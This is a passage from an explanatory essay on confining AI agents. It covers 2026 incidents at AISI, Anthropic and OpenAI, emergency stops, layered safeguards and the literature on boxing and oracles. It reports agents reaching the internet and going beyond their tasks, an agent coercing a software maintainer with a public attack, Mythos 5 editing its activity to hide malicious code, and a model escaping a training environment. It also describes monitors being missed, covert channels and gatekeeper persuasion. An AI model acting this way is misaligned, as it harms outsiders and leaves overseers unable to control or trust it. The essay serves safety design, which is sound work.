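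Records of real use could also help. If newer models stayed in scope during long, difficult tasks for ordinary users, it would be less likely that they behaved well in tests only because they recognised them. But developers cannot gather that evidence before they let people use the model. The most worrying behaviour of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared only during monitored use inside Anthropic, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic had reviewed the model for 24 hours before that wider use, which was too short to properly test long runs with network access.

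### What simulated tests can still reveal

The AISI incident allows a rough comparison between a simulation and the real internet. In the original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent. In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The simulation ranked the two models in the same order but gave much higher rates. The matching order is weak evidence that simulations predict real conduct, because the researchers designed the exercises after the incident and counted a different set of actions, and the original runs influenced one another. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic says its own simulated exercises do not predict real-world behaviour.

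Coercion by AI agents has occurred outside simulations as well as in them. Researchers had already seen models use blackmail in simulations when, in a case described by Anthropic (2026), the maintainer of a widely used software library rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. One case doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

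Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model states that its surroundings are simulated, because models made the same statement in real incidents, where it was false. OpenAI has also found simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from real use. This rate is low, but real sessions can vastly outnumber tests. Suppose a model makes this statement in 25 percent of tests and 0.76 percent of real sessions, with 1,000 real sessions for every test. About 97 percent of these statements would then come from real sessions. A model that is willing to do harm whenever it makes this statement would be dangerous, even though most of its statements during tests were correct.

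A model that attacks an imaginary maintainer hurts nobody, and can be compared to a nonviolent person who shoots an opponent in a video game. The comparison is reasonable if the model has good grounds for believing its surroundings are simulated and the rules of the exercise permit the attack. GPT-6 Astra often had good grounds, but its instructions did not permit the attack. Mythos 5 had neither good grounds nor permission in the incident. Testers can count every violation and report separately how often the model thought its surroundings were simulated and what evidence it had. If they discarded the runs in which it thought so, they would lose the cases that most resemble the real incidents.

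## Which confinement measures tolerate small faults?

Simulated tests are only a rough guide to how an agent will act elsewhere, so designers cannot rely on predicting its behaviour. They can still build confinement so that none of their mistakes is enough, by itself, to let the agent out. A small fault here means one that affects a single part of the barrier, such as a wrong setting, a crashed program or a leaked password. A measure tolerates the fault if nobody outside comes to harm before someone repairs it.

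### What each principle absorbs

| Principle | Fault it absorbs | Fault that can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No network connection at all | The software that filters traffic has a wrong setting | Someone plugs in a connection to solve a practical problem |
| Access denied unless listed | The designers forget a machine or service | An entry on the list allows more than they intended |
| Stopping when a check fails | The checking program crashes | The check runs but gives the wrong answer |
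| Limited credentials | Someone leaks a password, or an agent misuses it | The agent reaches a system that doesn't ask for one |
| Continuous testing of the barrier | A setting changes after the original inspection | The designers chose the dangerous setting on purpose |
| An independent means of stopping a run | The agent's own software fails to end the run | Nobody notices that the run needs stopping |

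In the sales-report story, the wrong setting gave the agent too much access, and nobody noticed for weeks because its ordinary work went well. Suppose the designers instead deny access to every machine they have not listed, and forget to list one the agent needs. The agent then cannot fetch the report on the first Monday, someone complains, and the company corrects the list.

Removing a network connection is safer than disabling it in settings, because no change of settings can then open it. But Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, point out that disconnection does not protect test results, monitoring systems or hardware from tampering.

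A check that stops the work when it breaks is said to fail closed. OpenAI applied this principle to staff decisions in August 2026. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The drawback of failing closed is that faults in the checks interrupt the work. A job that depends on three checks, each down 1 percent of the time at different moments, stops 3 percent of the time, which gives its users a reason to switch the checks off.

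Limited credentials reduce the damage an agent can do with the access it has. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. A password that opens one folder for ten minutes is little use elsewhere. But a password protects only systems that require one, so this measure would not have protected the stranger's customer records if that firm had left its machine unlocked. For actions that are hard to undo, an operator can require a person's approval each time. TechInformed reports that government agencies have recommended this for actions such as deleting critical records, and that they also want requests to delete logs held until a person has reviewed them.

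Continuous testing shortens the time a fault exists, but doesn't prevent it. A fault that appears at a random moment lasts 15 days on average if testers check every 30 days, and half a day if they check daily, provided that the check detects it. On 7 July 2026, AISI published an exercise in which it used some of the most capable AI models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. Three weeks later, it discovered that its agents had acted against outsiders over an internet connection. A search for misconfigurations would not have flagged that connection, because AISI had provided it on purpose.

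### Stopping a run from outside

An agent's own command to give up is a poor emergency stop because it can fail, as it did in the Opus 4.6 incident. An emergency stop should not depend on the agent or on the software that runs it.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitor or a member of staff first marks a job as stopped. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, arises because that software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. If Control Room crashes or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is back.

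Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so it acted on average once every 19 to 65 seconds. At that pace, it would have taken at most about two more actions in the 35 seconds after a decision to stop it.

The time before that decision matters more. Under its August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In an hour, an agent working at Mythos 5's pace takes 55 to 190 actions. According to 凤凰网, monitors can now also pause a job directly when the risk is high, which should shorten the wait in clear cases. AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it, but only after its security team had noticed unusual data transfers. Stopping an agent also cannot recall messages it has already sent.

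### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

Designers combine several safeguards so that if one fails, another can still work. This is called defence in depth. A second safeguard adds less protection if it fails for the same reasons as the first.

Suppose a network filter and a monitor each fail 5 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time. Now suppose a single cause, such as an administrator loading an outdated settings file, disables both 2 percent of the time. They then fail together at least eight times as often, even though each still fails 5 percent of the time.

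The exact figure is slightly higher because the two can also fail for separate reasons at the same moment. Let *c* be the probability of the shared cause, and *q* the probability that a safeguard fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. Each safeguard's total failure rate is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q* = 0.05, so with *c* at 2 percent, *q* is about 3.1 percent. The probability that both fail is

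*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2.1 percent.

From this starting point, some improvements help far more than others:

| Change to the design | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Halve each safeguard's own faults | 2.0% |
| Add a third safeguard with the same shared weakness | 2.0% |
| Halve the shared cause | 1.1% |
| Add a third safeguard that fails 5% of the time but shares nothing with the others | 0.1% |

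Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal a shared weakness, because each fails 5 percent of the time whether or not they share one. Testers have to check both at the same time, and repeat the test many times. In 100 joint tests, the chance of seeing both fail together at least once is about 22 percent if the safeguards are independent and about 88 percent if they share the weakness.

AI monitors may share weaknesses with the agents they watch, especially when the same company trained both. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that three US government bodies warned developers in October against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. Chris Painter, METR's president, had told Congress that leading companies relied almost entirely on such monitors because people cannot read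 so much data.

A monitor's independence also depends on what it reads. Copies of Mythos 5 shown single results without the run's history usually recognised them as real, but the model rarely did so during the run. A monitor built on the same model but shown only the raw results might therefore have caught the agent's mistake. OpenAI's automated investigators read an agent's available reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning can reveal a plan, but it could also lead the monitor to the same false conclusion. Using one monitor that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't would reduce this risk.

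### The 2017 guidelines

Babcock and colleagues had recommended layers of different kinds nine years earlier. They divide containment into seven problems: predicting what the AI could try, balancing security against usability, choosing mechanisms, deciding what information to withhold, preventing human error, detecting trouble, and keeping the system secure when one part breaks.

When they looked up the main sandboxing products in a public database of security flaws, they found that researchers had discovered critical flaws in every one of them within the previous two years. They therefore propose combining existing products instead of trusting any one. They sort the techniques into five categories:

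- physical disconnection;
- programming languages that limit what a program can do;
- limits that the operating system places on a running program;
- virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a real one;
- emulation, in which software carries out each of the program's instructions on its behalf.

Techniques in the same category tend to have similar weaknesses, so Babcock and colleagues expect two techniques from different categories to protect better than two from the same one. They would nest the layers so that an AI must break through all the inner layers before it can attack an outer one. A light container would use some of the layers of a medium one, which would use some of the layers of a heavy one.

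Tripwires are monitors that shut the AI down when they detect something suspicious. They are most clearly useful when an agent keeps trying to escape. Suppose each attempt to get past two independent safeguards has a 0.25 percent chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Over 400 attempts, the agent has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. If a tripwire catches nine out of ten failed attempts and ends the run, that chance drops to about 0.28 percent, no matter how many attempts the agent would otherwise have made.

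Developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that raises too many false alarms. If one run in 10,000 contains a real escape attempt and the tripwire wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless runs, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real attempt. OpenAI deals with this problem in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and more expensive automated investigators examine whatever the detectors flag.

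Keeping information from an AI has proved difficult. Babcock and colleagues recommend withholding details of the container and the people who run it, since an AI could use them to plan an escape. In April 2026, AISI reported that, despite its precautions, an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform had worked out which organisation was running it, who one of the human operators was, and when some of AISI's research had taken place. A safeguard that works only while the agent doesn't know where it is should therefore not count as a full layer of confinement.

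Parts of the guidelines fit today's agents poorly. Babcock and colleagues had in mind an AI that might be cleverer than people and want to escape, handled by a few staff whom the developer could screen and train. But the agents in the 2026 incidents mostly treated their actions as part of their task, and developers' employees now use agents for everyday work. Layering helps in both situations because a barrier that holds will stop both mistaken and hostile agents.

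The advice on usability also still holds. Babcock and colleagues warn that if a container is too awkward to use, a researcher may work within it up to a point and then break something essential to its security to get around a limitation.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each changed their security after agents had reached real systems, but the faults they had to correct were different.

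| Organisation | Assumption that broke | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Agents with internet access would use it only for the task | Tighter control of access, live monitoring, redesigned tests |
| Anthropic | The test environments had no internet access | Automatic halts, no live internet in internal evaluations |
| OpenAI | The restrictions on a training environment covered every route out | Offline training, constant testing of the barrier, a central stop |

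AISI made its changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and describes them as a first phase. Staff now monitor evaluations live. This is particularly important for AISI because an agent allowed some internet access can misuse that access without any barrier failing.

Anthropic's monitors now halt runs that unexpectedly reach the internet. A working monitor of this kind would have stopped Mythos 5's run at about its thirtieth action, preventing the remaining 98 percent. In October, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

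After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, along with new network controls. It designed the controls so that a break-in at one job or supporting service would not by itself open a route to the internet. It also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when nobody is using them.

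On 20 September, a research model nevertheless gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later reported that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026), the model had found a gap in the restrictions, and the emergency stop did not work. If so, two safeguards failed in the same incident, which shows why operators need to test an emergency stop before they rely on it. The incident does not prove that the August design was wrong, because OpenAI had only started to introduce the new controls.

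In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now.

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop is useful because it does not depend on the internet block working.

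OpenAI also uses its strongest models to attack the barrier in tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways out of virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Experts had just strengthened the environment, so a single inspection by people would probably have missed some of these faults. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside company, Cathedral, would join the next round of testing. Outsiders may notice faults that a company's own staff and models overlook. Johnson reports that the US guidance similarly asks developers to work with independent auditors.

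Removing live internet access tolerates more faults than the other changes, because a model that misreads its instructions cannot reach outsiders as long as it stays disconnected. AISI is less free to do this, because its tests are partly meant to find out what an attacker with internet access could achieve.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Even a perfectly configured barrier can fail because of a bug in its code. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to take years. Verifying the seL4 microkernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

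The proofs have precise limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of a library for RISC-V chips. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library, which carry out one sequence of instructions at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. If the limit were 16 bytes, for example, the proof would cover about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> inputs, far more than anyone could test, but not an input of 17 bytes.

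It also does not settle how the library behaves in a program that runs several sequences at once, or whether the library does what its users want. It would not have prevented Anthropic's own incidents, where the fault was in the configuration.

Proofs about widely used libraries could still make layered safeguards more independent. If a network filter and a monitor rely on the same library, one library bug can disable both. Removing that bug reduces *c*, the shared-cause term in the two-safeguard calculation, which helps much more than fixing a fault in only one safeguard.

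### What the safeguards cost

Testers who cut off an agent's internet access may underestimate what it could do in an attacker's hands, because the agent will fail any challenge that requires a public tool it cannot download. Developers can copy websites and tools into the sandbox, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need.

OpenAI reports that securing its research environments was very expensive and caused delays. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. In mid-August, many training and evaluation jobs for its Astra models were still on hold, waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the delays had affected safety research too.

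Every additional safeguard also brings settings and software that can go wrong. Suppose a new monitor reduces the chance of a breach from 2 percent to 1 percent, but needs access to so many systems that a mistake in its configuration could open another route. If the chance of that is 1.5 percent, the total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.985, or about 2.5 percent, which is higher than the 2 percent risk without the monitor. Removing parts avoids this problem, and OpenAI's August changes included removing shared services that might have been vulnerable.

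A central emergency stop is a single point of failure. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs that use its most capable models. A crash would stop them all, which is inconvenient but safe. But if a bug makes Control Room keep approving jobs that somebody has stopped, the emergency stop is lost for all of them, and nobody will notice until they try to stop one. Operators can find such a fault only by regularly trying to stop real jobs. The Australian guidance also recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures.

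## How far should safety rest on confinement?

An emergency stop helps only if a person or a program notices in time that a run has gone wrong. Designers therefore have to decide how much safety should depend on confinement and how much on the AI system itself. Writers disagree about this, partly because they have different systems in mind. Some mean a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and others mean the agents of 2026. A change is "small" here if it alters very little of the environment, such as a single sentence that a confined system might send its operator.

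### Usefulness as a leak

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether people could develop a superintelligence inside a sealed virtual world. He concluded that a perfectly sealed world would be pointless, because people benefit from a system only if it affects them. Even watching it lets information out. A superintelligence that understood the people watching could work out how to persuade them to let it out, perhaps by offering a cure that it could deliver only from outside. Keeping it ignorant of people would help, but the design of its world would still contain clues about its makers.

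This argument applies even if every setting is correct and the software has no bugs, because the operator can still decide to let the system out. Chalmers nevertheless thought confinement made sense for earlier, less capable systems, which people could observe for a while before giving them more access.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) takes up Chalmers's problem and proposes a protocol that might delay harm while people benefit from the system. Yampolskiy connects the problem with Lampson's covert channels. He gives an example of such a channel in *The AI containment problem*, where an AI sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. He considers secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes his protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

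Some evidence on persuasion comes from a role-playing game in which one person plays a boxed AI and tries, by text alone, to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to release it. According to Ruby and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky played five of these games as the AI and Justin Corwin played 26. Both persuaded many, but not all, of their gatekeepers. The games suggest that an AI need not be superintelligent to persuade someone to release it. But a gatekeeper who gives in loses only a game, and Yudkowsky has not published his conversations, so outsiders cannot judge whether the same arguments would work on someone guarding a real system.

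### An AI that only answers questions

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a more limited design, the oracle, which is a confined AI that only answers questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accepts that oracles are not particularly safe, because people can fall into traps, give in to manipulation or come to depend on the answers. It still calls them strictly safer than general AIs and recommends further precautions.

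An oracle is called "strictly safer" because the same system, given free access to the world, could do any harm that the oracle can do through its answers, and would have other options as well. But the comparison assumes that people behave the same way in both cases. If operators trust the box, they may put a more dangerous system in it or check its answers less carefully.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two kinds of control over an AI, according to a summary by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Developers can limit what the AI is able to do or shape what it wants. Confinement, or boxing, is one of four ways to limit its abilities, along with giving it incentives to cooperate, deliberately stunting it, and setting tripwires. Bostrom argues that developers must have either kind of control in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may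 be too powerful for anyone to constrain. On this view, a box is valuable mainly while people are still working on the AI's motives.

### The nuclear power station

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, expects any single box to fail and proposes four levels of defence modelled on nuclear safety:

| Level | Nuclear power station | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | The reactor's physics limits a runaway reaction | The system halts or reports an error when something goes wrong |
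| Monitoring | Emergency rods drop in when detectors register too many neutrons | Circuit breakers stop the system if it turns against its owners or starts to increase its own abilities |
| Barriers | A concrete building keeps radioactive material in | The system has no connection to the outside world |
| Remote measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets protect people nearby | Programs elsewhere try to stop a system that has escaped |

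Turchin wants to keep an AI at a level where it is useful but cannot break its confinement, much as a power station's operators keep a chain reaction steady instead of preventing it. He guesses that an AI equivalent to about ten people working together would be safe enough, a figure he calls an intuitive bet, and that one equivalent to more than 1,000 would break most defences. He gives the barriers alone something like a 10 percent chance of stopping a hostile AI.

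He relies instead on numbers. If four independent levels each fail 10 percent of the time, all four fail together only once in 10,000 times. Even poor measures add up. Turchin lists about 30 and supposes that each fails 90 percent of the time, which gives

0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 4.2 percent

as the chance that all of them fail. A sandbox that needs 20 conditions to hold at once becomes less reliable with every condition added, but here any one of the 30 measures is enough to stop the AI.

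The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that every measure applies to any given accident. Many of Turchin's measures are meant to detect an AI that is improving itself or hiding its thoughts, and the agents in Anthropic's incidents did neither. If only five of the 30 measures apply, the chance that all five fail is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent.

The other assumption is that the measures fail independently. Turchin mentions Yudkowsky's objection that a powerful enough agent may get through every stage. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is so capable that no measure stops it, and otherwise each measure fails 90 percent of the time. The chance of total failure is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.042, or about 14 percent. More measures of the same kind cannot bring it below 10 percent, because the agent's ability is a cause of failure that they all share.

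Anthropic's incidents also test Turchin's second level. He hopes to catch an AI when it turns against its owners but has not yet learned to conceal its thoughts, a period that might last only a millisecond. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The monitors that read the models' reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness missed the Mythos 5 run. The model had hidden nothing, but its reasoning led the monitors to treat the internet as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught this behaviour reliably.

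Turchin concludes that confinement must eventually fail, so people should use the most powerful systems as seldom as possible. If each use carries a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding one is about 90 percent over 1,000 uses, but a million uses would make a disaster practically certain. An operator could therefore ask a powerful AI once to write a narrow program for finding drugs, and then use that program every day. This advice suits a system that people consult occasionally, but it is of little help to a company whose agents take thousands of actions in a single run.

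Turchin himself points out that the analogy has limits. Radioactive contamination weakens with distance and time, whereas an escaped AI could gain resources and become harder to stop. Some nuclear safeguards have also made things worse. At Chernobyl, the tips of the emergency rods briefly increased the reaction the rods were meant to stop, and the accident happened during a safety test.

### Faults that engineers can fix

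Another position is based on the failures of 2026. In July, Anthropic wrote that several layers of defence, at the company and at its testing partner, could have prevented its incidents. Neither company knew the network was open until additional monitoring revealed it that month. No model had to get past a safeguard or find an unknown flaw, because the network was already open.

The best argument for this position is that other industries have become very safe despite unreliable parts. Turchin notes that airline pilots typically make several mistakes an hour, yet accidents happen only about once in a million flights, because a second pilot and several other safeguards catch the mistakes. Aviation and nuclear power improved by studying large numbers of small accidents. AI developers now have such accidents to study, and they can correct a network setting without first working out how to give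 an AI good motives.

AISI's incident fits this account less well. AISI had opened the network on purpose, so there was no wrong setting to correct. AISI reports that when someone publicly questioned Mythos 5's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Aircraft inspectors don't face this kind of deliberate concealment from a worn part. AISI also acknowledges that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Engineers learn from an accident about the model that caused it, but the next model may be able to do more.

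### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement disappears once each position is matched to a level of capability. Chalmers's argument concerns a system that can reliably manipulate its operators, so it has little bearing on an agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise. A good safety record with today's agents would likewise be weak evidence about a superintelligence. But capability is hard to express as one number. Turchin observes that danger depends on a mixture of particular skills, knowledge of the world and general problem-solving, and also on what a system controls. An autopilot with modest abilities, for example, is dangerous because it steers a heavy vehicle.

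The amount of contact with people also matters. If an oracle answers one question a month, several people can review every answer, and Turchin recommends that no single person be able to release an AI. An agent that reads web pages and writes to strangers has contacts that its operator never chose and cannot train to resist persuasion. AISI says that in several cases its agents came close to succeeding, and people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them.

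Perhaps the deepest disagreement is about whether people could survive a failure. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) compare failures of narrow AI, built for limited tasks, with ordinary security breaches, but argue that failures of general AI have a fundamentally different impact. In his 2020 paper on controllability, Yampolskiy adds that people will get only one chance at the hardest control problem, and that there is no partial safety where humanity's survival is at stake.

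The argument that we have only one chance is a serious objection to learning from accidents. Engineers can repair the confinement and compensate the firm if a failure exposes one firm's records, but if a failure ends human control, nobody is left to apply the lesson. The claim about partial safety goes too far, though. Reducing the chance of an irreversible disaster from 10 percent to 1 percent would be very valuable, though not enough.

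People also disagree about whether good motives are easier to establish than secure confinement. Engineers can test confinement without the model and repeat the test whenever a setting changes. They cannot inspect motives in the same way, and a model's answers about right and wrong may not match its actions, as AISI's experiments showed. But a model with good motives keeps them wherever it runs, including on customers' computers that the developer does not control, while confinement has to be rebuilt for each new environment.

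Developers would still need to confine AI agents even if they could verify that the agents had good motives, because a well-meaning agent can mistake someone else's computer for part of its task.

Confinement also protects only against AIs whose developers use it. Turchin notes that effective confinement may give an advantage to projects that care less about safety, because it restrains and slows the careful ones. Chalmers thought that somebody would probably build an unconfined AI eventually, so it would be better if the first one were benign. Developers therefore have a reason to work on an AI's motives even if their own confinement is excellent.

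### Does chaos confine the prisoner too?

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that no intelligence could carry out a kind of plan that appears in some stories about superintelligence. In these stories, a boxed AI makes one remark that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events, all foreseen by the AI, that ends with it taking over the world. The paper argues that somewhere along the chain, the remark's effects would pass through a chaotic system, where tiny unknown differences grow exponentially until prediction fails.

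AI Impacts compares three games. Most people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so greater intelligence is no help. In chess, machines play much better than people. In pinball, nobody can predict where the ball will go after more than a few bounces, because its motion is chaotic. A machine could still beat a person at pinball, but only by reacting faster or keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

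The same limit may apply to persuasion. A superintelligence might want to simulate its operator's brain, try thousands of sentences on the simulation and send the one that worked. AI Impacts reports that chaos in neurons typically takes effect in less than a second. Even the best physically possible copy of a brain would therefore soon differ from the original in whatever depends on that chaos. AI Impacts acknowledges that much human behaviour remains predictable, because some of it doesn't depend on chaotic activity, and chaotic activity can have predictable averages.

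The argument is sound against a plan that depends on one exact chain of distant events, but much weaker against an agent that can see what happens and adjust. In AI Impacts' own example, nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about ten days ahead, but people can partly control it, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjust their actions every day.

Suppose the error in an agent's estimate of a situation doubles every day, starting at 1 percent of what its plan can tolerate. Without further information, the plan fails after about 6.6 days. But if the agent can observe the situation daily and correct the error back to 1 percent, the error never exceeds 2 percent, and the plan can continue indefinitely. The agent only needs to forecast one day ahead. If it can look and act only once a week, the error grows 128-fold between corrections and passes the limit.

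Mythos 5 worked this way during the incident that Anthropic studied. When one step towards publishing its software failed, it looked for another, so it did not need to know at the start which steps would work.

A plan can also succeed without exact forecasts if many different chains of events lead to the same result. A confined AI that promises its operators great wealth doesn't need to know what they will say next. The human players in the box games persuaded their gatekeepers without simulating anyone's brain. An AI may therefore be able to escape even though chaos makes it unlikely that it could find a perfect sentence for any person and any purpose.

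For a designer, what matters most is how much feedback the box allows. Consider a plan with 30 steps, each of which succeeds 80 percent of the time. Its chance of success depends heavily on what happens after a failed step:

| After a failed step | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot try again | 0.1% |
| The agent tries again until it succeeds, and nobody notices | 100% |
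| Each failure has a 10% chance of alerting someone who ends the run | 48% |
| Each failure has a 50% chance of alerting someone who ends the run | 3% |

An oracle that gives one short answer and never learns what effect it had is close to the first row, while an agent with an open network and no monitor is in the second. The argument from chaos therefore supports severe confinement, with few messages, long delays and no news from outside. It gives little reassurance about agents that work by reading the results of their own actions.

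### What institutions now ask for

After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic and AISI emphasised different parts of the problem. Anthropic says that secure infrastructure will always be only one of several necessary layers, and it wants Claude to behave well when the other layers fail. AISI concludes that evaluators should assume a capable model may go beyond its task, and should limit the possible harm in advance. In its view, good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within bounds.

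These demands are compatible because Anthropic's sets a standard for the model and AISI's sets one for the environment. Each is meant for cases where the other protection may have failed. For example, if the environment failed in 2 percent of runs and the model would misuse the opening 5 percent of the time, harm would follow in 0.1 percent of runs, assuming the failures are independent.

The two standards conflict only if developers use progress on one as an excuse to relax the other. If a developer trusts the model and so lets the environment's failure rate rise to 20 percent, harm becomes ten times as common, even though the model is no worse. Something similar contributed to AISI's incident. AISI had not told the agents to avoid misusing the internet or manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

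In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced models with powerful insiders. The comparison suits both standards. A bank tries to hire honest people, but it still requires a second signature on large payments and keeps records that the person making a payment cannot alter. These controls don't imply that the bank suspects a particular employee, and they also protect it when an honest employee makes a mistake or has a password stolen.

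Models differ from human insiders in ways that call for stricter controls. An employee who steals may lose a career or go to prison, but a model has no comparable stake. Employees also make mostly separate mistakes. A bank can expect about one error a day if each of its 1,000 employees has a 0.1 percent daily chance of misreading a rule, but 1,000 copies of one model given the same badly worded rule may nearly all misread it at once. The bank can also give an employee more authority after years of good work, but a new version of a model may behave differently from the one that earned the trust.

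Comparing an agent to an insider doesn't settle how much access to give it. Insiders need access to be useful, so a company that treats an agent as one will start with the access the job requires and add controls. For AISI's cyber tests, by contrast, staff must now justify internet access before granting it. Both approaches can be reasonable, because AISI's tests ask an agent with its safeguards switched off to break into a computer, while a company that uses an agent to handle invoices leaves the safeguards on.
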